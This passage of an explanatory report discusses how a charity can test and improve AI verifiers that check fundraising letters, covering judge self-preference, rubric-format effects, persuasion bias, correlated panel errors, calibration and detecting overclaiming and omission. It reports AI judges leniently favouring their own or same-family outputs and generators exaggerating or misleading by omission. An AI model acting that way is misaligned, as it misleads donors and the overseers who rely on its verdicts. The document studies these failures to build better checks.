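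Some apparent favouritism may come from repeated mistakes. If GPT-5 misunderstood a programming problem when it wrote the code, it could misunderstand it again when judging the code. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, so hard cases alone do not explain the favouritism. However, the ratio can't be used to tell a repeated mistake from a preference. The charity needs to catch the false sentence whatever the cause.

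Using another developer's model helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or a base design, and also if both are accurate. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore share many mistakes.

Giving the verifier evidence is a better safeguard than relying on what it learned in training. If the source record gives the lifetime of a net, for example, the verifier can compare the sentence with the record. In the studies of political chatbots, GPT-4o checked claims from other OpenAI models. Its web search should have reduced the effect of beliefs it shared with those models, but the comparison with professional fact-checkers covered only GPT-4o's own messages, so that comparison can't rule out leniency towards OpenAI models.

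### Order and labels in the rubric

The format of the rubric can change a grade even when the text being graded stays the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) asked five models to score answers from 1 to 5. They then listed the grades in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. These changes altered 16 to 28% of GPT-4o's scores and up to 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small model. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-4o's output can vary even at its least random setting.

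Most of the changes were small, and GPT-4o's agreement with human scores hardly changed. On one benchmark, its rank correlation with those scores was 0.57 in the usual format and between 0.56 and 0.59 in the others. A different format may therefore have little effect on a comparison of generators but still change whether a letter near the pass mark passes. Error rates need to be measured again after a change of format, as they do after a change of demonstrations.

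Adding a reference answer had a larger effect. An answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4 pulled several models' scores towards that number, while a full-marks answer gave some of the best agreement with people. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a full-marks reference, which for the charity would be an accurate letter that takes no liberties. A single example from the middle of the scale could pull other scores towards it, which is another reason to include every grade when showing faulty letters.

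### A test with paired letters

The charity can test whether persuasive wording changes its verifier's grades by writing two versions of each letter with the same facts, one plain and one persuasive. People confirm that the facts match before they see any grades. The verifier then grades each version in a separate call, and the charity compares the grades.

People need to check that the reworded versions keep their original meaning. In the study of scientific claims, four researchers judged that 81.8% of 282 reworded claims had done so, but only 74.5% of the convincing versions had. A generator may also correct a fault that was meant to stay in the text for the test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) asked models to argue for false claims, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. If a generator corrected a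 faulty letter while making it more persuasive, the verifier would be right to pass the new version but would look biased towards persuasive writing.

Suppose the charity writes 100 pairs and drops 20 because the facts don't match. Of the remaining pairs, 40 contain a fault and 40 are acceptable.

| | Flagged in both versions | Flagged only when plain | Flagged only when persuasive | Passed in both versions |
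|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 faulty pairs | 22 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 40 acceptable pairs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 34 |

The verifier catches 32 of the 40 faulty letters when they are plain (sensitivity 0.80) but only 24 when they are persuasive (0.60). The verdict changes for 12 faulty pairs, and in 10 of these only the persuasive version passes. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The acceptable letters show no sign of bias, since the verdict changes for five pairs, three in one direction and two in the other.

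Most of the acceptable letters passed regardless of wording, so we need the scores as well as these verdicts to tell whether persuasive wording raised every score or only hid the faults. A higher pass mark would correct an equal rise for all letters, but not, for example, a rise of 15 points for faulty letters and 3 for acceptable ones.

Persuasive letters also tend to be longer. A third version, plain but padded with neutral sentences to the length of the persuasive one, would show how much of the difference is due to length. The charity should grade the plain version twice to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

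The result may hold for only one kind of persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. The task seemed to matter more than the scoring method. On the three tests that used a judge, a second judge ranked the models almost identically in two (correlations of at least 0.97) and fairly similarly in the third (0.73). These tests measured how well models persuade, not how easily verifiers are swayed, but they are still a reason for the charity to include several kinds of persuasive letter, such as emotional stories and arguments full of figures, and to report the results for each.

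### Removing the rhetoric or changing the verifier

One remedy is to extract each claim, restate it plainly and check only the restatement. The small effects in the study of scientific claims suggest that claim checking is already fairly resistant to style, but that study didn't compare plainly restated claims with whole letters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives prompts that extract self-contained claims and then show the verifier the full response again as context. This helps the verifier interpret each claim, but it brings the rhetoric back. Plain restatement can also delete words such as "proven", so the charity would need to check the original wording separately for added certainty.

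Choosing a verifier from another model family is easy and should remove most of the family preference, which was 3 to 8 points in the comparisons by Awuni and colleagues. It doesn't protect against errors that many families share.

A panel of verifiers may seem to solve this, but its members often make the same mistakes. Asking one model repeatedly adds very little. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482 by taking a majority of five votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, and calculated how many independent votes they were worth:

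effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counted disagreement with the majority of 100 people as an error, and some of the items were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority reading.

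Specialised judges may not add much independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which is a different kind of judge.

Panels can still reduce bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families lowered self-preference without lowering accuracy, although some bias remained. The voting rule affects how many faults a panel catches. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones, but they needed human labels to choose that threshold. The panel still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid items because the judges were lenient and four of them rarely rejected the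 same item.

### Adjusting confidence with CaLLM

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) presents CaLLM, a method that corrects a judge's confidence without retraining the model. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers and is 80% confident in the longer one, but people prefer the longer one in only 65% of such cases. CaLLM would lower the judge's confidence towards 65%. It uses multicalibration, which searches a numerical representation of the texts for groups where the judge's confidence differs from people's choices, and corrects many groups at once. The developer doesn't have to name the groups in advance, though naming them reduced the errors further.

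Across five datasets, CaLLM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for error linked to answer position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. It also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It can move one text's confidence across the cutoff without changing another's, so it can change individual verdicts, which a correction to the total cannot do.

The tests covered only choices between two answers, and the researchers leave the scoring of single texts to future work. The labels were mostly human preferences. If donors like long, moving letters, a verifier calibrated to their choices will favour such letters too. To use the method for fact-checking, the charity would need experts to label letters for accuracy, including enough long letters, emotional letters and letters from each generator.

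Two hundred labels would probably be too few. After correction, the error linked to position was 2.8% on the largest dataset (about 73,900 comparisons) and 13.4% on the smallest (709), although small samples also make the error harder to measure.

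## Whether a verifier can judge liberties and unsound arguments

Experts who label letters for accuracy should agree that an invented death toll is false, but they may disagree about whether the word "proven" is justified or whether a letter is misleading if it leaves out disappointing second-year results. Some researchers think a verifier can grade such faults in addition to plain errors. Sceptics reply that people disagree too much about these faults for there to be a right answer.

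### Six ways to mislead with few false claims

These examples use invented facts about the malaria charity, some of them new.

| Way of misleading | The record | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Selective omission | Cases fell 14% in the first year and rose back in the second | "Cases fell 14% in the first year." |
| Added certainty | One trial found fewer cases | "Nets are proven to reduce malaria." |
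| Overgeneralisation | The trial covered 412 villages in one country | "Nets cut malaria by 14% across Africa." |
| Causal language for a correlation | Children in homes with nets miss less school | "Nets keep children in school." |
| Vague ranking | The charity came third of four in a donor survey | "One of the most trusted malaria charities." |
| Conclusion that does not follow | A net costs $5, and the trial found 14% fewer cases | "Your $5 will cut a village's malaria by 14%." |

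The sentence with the omission is true. Nobody can check the ranking, because it names neither a measure nor a list. The other four sentences claim more than the record supports, some of them much more.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* uses the term "overclaiming" for overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim. The paper found no dedicated measure of overclaiming. One substitute it used was a program that rates how certain each sentence sounds, from 1 to 6. But a sentence can sound certain without overclaiming if the evidence is strong, as with "Smoking causes lung cancer", so a verifier has to compare the wording with the evidence.

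### Evidence that verifiers can grade liberties

Some liberties have clear grammatical signs. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three of them in 4,900 summaries by ten models: dropping the numbers to describe a whole category ("nets reduce malaria"), putting a past result in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had at least one of these features in their conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. With an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's number rose to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. These models date from early 2025 or before, but the result is a reason not to rely on telling a generator to be accurate.

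Rules this precise should be easy to apply, but they don't measure harm. In one published example, a summary changed "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would notice. In another, the summary called a procedure a "safe and effective treatment option", when the abstract had reported that surgeons could perform it safely and successfully. Peters and Chin-Yee count both changes, though they accept that a broader statement is sometimes justified.

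In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) tried to separate serious faults from slight ones. They reduced each of 51 recent computer science papers to an overview averaging 463 words. An AI agent then rewrote each full paper from its overview and the original figures, tables, references and, where available, code.

The check on the rewritten papers has two stages. First, GPT-5.4 lists every verifiable claim in a section and labels it supported, neutral or contradictory. Contradictions are major if they involve wrong numbers, fabricated results or wrong descriptions of the method, and minor if they involve overly strong generalisations or imprecise wording. Then a second agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, re-examines each contradiction with access to the original paper's files, and can change the label to supported or neutral.

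| Writing agent | Major contradictions per paper | Coverage of key points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 10.2 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 3.59 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 3.49 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | 3.86 |
| Claude Code team, Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 3.82 |

Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the major flags by hand and found that 96% were genuine. They did not look for contradictions that the first stage had missed, and the second stage can't find those either, because it only reviews existing flags. The published counts include only the flags left after the second stage, so they do not show how many it reversed. A charity that copied the design should record that number, because a second agent that almost never reverses a flag may not be worth paying for.

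The results and the check by hand also cover only major contradictions, and overly strong generalisations count as minor. The study is therefore good evidence that a verifier can recognise a wrong number when it has the original, but it provides very little evidence about such generalisations.

One of the major flags did concern reasoning. A rewritten paper about computer animation said that each of its corrections improved one measure without making the others much worse, but its own table showed that adding the first correction raised the rate of another error from 0.50 to 0.92. The conclusion was wrong even though the figures were right, and the verifier had the evidence it needed to detect the error.

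*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) graded overstatement directly. Eight language models read the evidence in machine learning papers and scored 10,641 claims from their abstracts and introductions. The scale ran from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clear overstatement. One demonstration compared different wordings of a claim against the same evidence. A version that claimed to "formally prove" a result scored 0.85 because the paper contained only experiments. A version that began "our observations suggest" and made a more modest claim scored 0.1.

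Two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed with the models' scores at an alpha of 0.62. That is respectable for a graded judgment, though the sample is small. James and colleagues had kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, which may have removed some of the most disputed cases. They then trained a small model to predict the average of the eight models' scores. It reached a concordance of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the best untrained model. A concordance of 1 would require getting both the order and the scale of the scores right. The small model learned the panel's standard, which a charity might not share.

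### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

A fallacy is an argument whose conclusion does not follow, although it may seem to. Many fallacies follow a legitimate pattern of reasoning. For example, citing a climatologist on the climate is a reasonable appeal to expert opinion, but citing a talk-show host on it is the fallacy of appeal to authority. The two arguments can have the same form, and the difference is whether the person cited is an expert.

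*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) tested whether detectors can tell fallacies from valid arguments that use the same pattern. A language model wrote the valid arguments for the test. A small classifier trained on one benchmark wrongly flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own valid arguments, but 58.9% of those the language model wrote.

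To rule out the possibility that the new arguments were simply harder, Singh and colleagues wrote a second set in the same way, on the same topics, but with a different pattern of reasoning. The classifier labelled only 0.4% of these as the original fallacy and 85.9% as the fallacy that matched their new pattern. It had learned to recognise the pattern but could not tell whether the argument used it properly. Three general-purpose language models with no training on the benchmark showed the same tendency.

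Existing benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they contain so few sound arguments of this kind. Two annotators found only 3 among 183 "valid" examples from four benchmarks. If a charity tests its verifier only on fallacious letters and plain factual ones, the verifier might score well and then reject every letter that quotes a malaria researcher. The test set should pair each unsound argument with a sound one of the same form.

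### Where people disagree

Sceptics can point out that people often disagree about such judgments. In the property-listing project, Wu and colleagues used a language model to identify selling points, such as a bright room, that a home's data might justify. In a check of 636 samples, the model and people agreed about 60% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Most disagreements concerned subjective features such as aesthetics and style. If the labels were yes-or-no and both answers equally common, guessing would give 50% agreement, and 60% would mean a kappa of only 0.2.

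The same judge can agree with people much more often on one question than on another. *ReLay* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check plain-language summaries of medical research. The model matched the majority of three medical annotators 90.9% of the time when judging whether the source supported a claim. Pairs of those annotators agreed on 86 to 90% of claims. It matched the majority of four annotators only 60% of the time when judging whether a summary reinforced biased framing of protected groups, and pairs of annotators agreed on 40 to 100% of those summaries.

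Verifiers disagree with one another most about liberties too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, three models judged whether online videos supported the claims that an AI search tool had attributed to them. All three had the same instructions, which defined an overstated claim as one that exaggerates the certainty or scope of the evidence. The published rates imply these shares of the 4,080 general-knowledge claims:

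| Judge | Overstated | Unsupported for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.3% | 7.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 5.6% |

The judges found similar amounts of other kinds of unsupported material, but GPT-5.2 labeled about 30 times as many claims overstated as Gemini did. Models can apply different cutoffs even when the definition they are given sounds clear.

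In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), annotators agreed more about fallacies than about the emotions an argument aroused. Emotional framing also made people worse at spotting fallacies. Experts who label emotional letters may therefore miss some unsound ones, and a verifier that catches them will be marked wrong when it is scored against the experts' labels.

### What a score means when experts disagree

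Suppose that 60% of experts would reject "nearly a fifth" as a description of 14%, and 40% would accept it. Two experts chosen at random would then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A verifier that always rejects the phrase would agree with a random expert 60% of the time, and no verifier could do better. An agreement rate of 60% could therefore come from the best possible verifier on a disputed question or from a poor one on an easy question. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the experts agree with each other.

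Low agreement also changes what the verifier measures. It is a fact that 19% is more than a third higher than 14%, but someone has to choose how much exaggeration a letter may contain, and the verifier can only match that choice. If a charity corrects its verifier's totals with its own experts' labels, the result estimates the share of letters that those experts would reject. A panel of donors could reject a different share of the same letters without anyone having made a mistake.

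The scores can still be useful even though the standard is a choice, just as exam candidates can tell whether they passed even though the exam board chose the pass mark. But a charity that reports "4% of our letters are misleading" should say whose standard it used.

### Writing the standard down

The charity can start by setting rules for what counts as a liberty. It might decide that a figure may differ from the record by at most 5% of its value, that "proven" requires at least two trials, that a causal verb requires a randomised trial, and that a ranking must name its measure. Any stricter legal rule would take priority. Under these rules, "one in seven" is acceptable for 14%, but "nearly a fifth" is not, and neither is the causal claim "nets keep children in school".

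There is good evidence that clearer rules help. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 language models and the three researchers themselves as human coders. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another. The texts that people disagreed about also tended to be the ones that models disagreed about, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the texts or the instructions. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and the more capable models.

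Nakamura and colleagues also warn that mechanical rules can miss the meaning they were meant to capture. For example, a rule against the word "proven" would not catch "beyond any doubt". Checking therefore still requires some judgment, so some disagreement will remain.

Coarser grades can reduce that disagreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied whether models stand by a claim when a user disputes it. When outcomes were sorted under four labels, a judge model and an expert had a kappa of 0.52, and two experts had 0.54. Merging the labels into two raised agreement to 0.67. A charity using the five-grade scale for liberties could likewise ask only whether a phrase is a 3 or worse, but the answer would no longer distinguish an exaggeration from an invention.

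When experts still disagree, the charity should keep every label. James and colleagues kept all the individual scores in their training data because they considered some disagreement about overstatement legitimate. Suppose four experts all give one sentence a 3, while another sentence gets two 1s and two 5s. Both average 3, but the experts agree that the first sentence exaggerates, while half of them think the second is invented. An editor needs to see severity and disagreement as separate numbers, just as a verifier's rubric should keep severity separate from confidence.

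Nakamura and colleagues propose running several models and sending the texts on which they differ for human review. The amount of human review depends on how often the models differ. In the audit of video claims, the three judges all gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 85.0% of the general claims. At that rate, a charity with 4,000 claims to check would have to review 600. It would also need to check a sample of the other 3,400, since models can agree on a mistake.

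*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that a model's reasons and highlighted passages can meaningfully influence people who settle disputed labels. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they read the verifier's. They can reconsider afterwards, since the verifier's reasons may point to a line in the source they overlooked.

### Noticing what is missing

None of these rules catches the letter that leaves out the second year. Suppose it reads: "We tested nets in 412 villages. Malaria cases fell by 14% in the first year. A net costs $5." A claim checker finds three claims, all supported, and scores the letter 3 / 3, or 1. An honest version that adds the second-year result scores 4 / 4, which is also 1. The score counts only the claims a letter makes, so the checker can't distinguish the two letters.

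The accuracy figures for political chatbots have the same gap. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior author of both large 2025 studies, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could score 100 for accuracy on every claim and still give voters only one side of an issue.

To find an omission, the verifier has to start from the record and look for each important fact in the text. Miyai and colleagues did this to produce the coverage scores shown earlier. A language model listed the points in each section of the original paper and rated their importance, and the researchers reviewed the list. A judge then scored each point from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully described). Their check for contradictions covers only claims that the rewritten paper makes, so it can't detect omissions. Sonnet 4.6 had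 the best coverage but made more than three times as many major contradictions as GPT-5.4, so neither check can replace the other.

A charity's list should be much shorter, because there isn't room in a letter for a whole trial report. It needs only the facts that could change a donor's decision, such as the second-year result. The verifier should judge each fact separately instead of averaging the results. It also needs a grade between true and false for the letter as a whole. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes a truth detector with a "partially truthful" category that includes omission.

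This works only if the record includes the facts that weaken the text's claims. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. If a charity used only the abstract of its trial as the record, the verifier could approve an exaggeration that the full paper contradicts.

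Where the record is silent, the verifier has to work out what a reader would conclude and look for reasons to doubt it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, describe a method that could help. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combines them with the claim's starting score. With one argument on each side, it is

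- if the argument against is stronger: score = start − start × (against − for)
- otherwise: score = start + (1 − start) × (for − against)

For example, the conclusion that $5 will cut a village's malaria by 14% might start with a score of 0.5. The supporting argument is that the trial found such a reduction (strength 0.4). The opposing argument is that $5 buys one net and a village needs hundreds (strength 0.9). The score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the verifier rejects the conclusion. If the model doesn't generate the opposing argument, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, and the conclusion passes.

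In tests on three sets of claims, the method was about as accurate as simpler prompts, and none of the tests measured omission. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of an argument is subjective, so experts who disagree about a letter may also disagree about the 0.9. But an editor who spots a missing argument can add it and recalculate the score.
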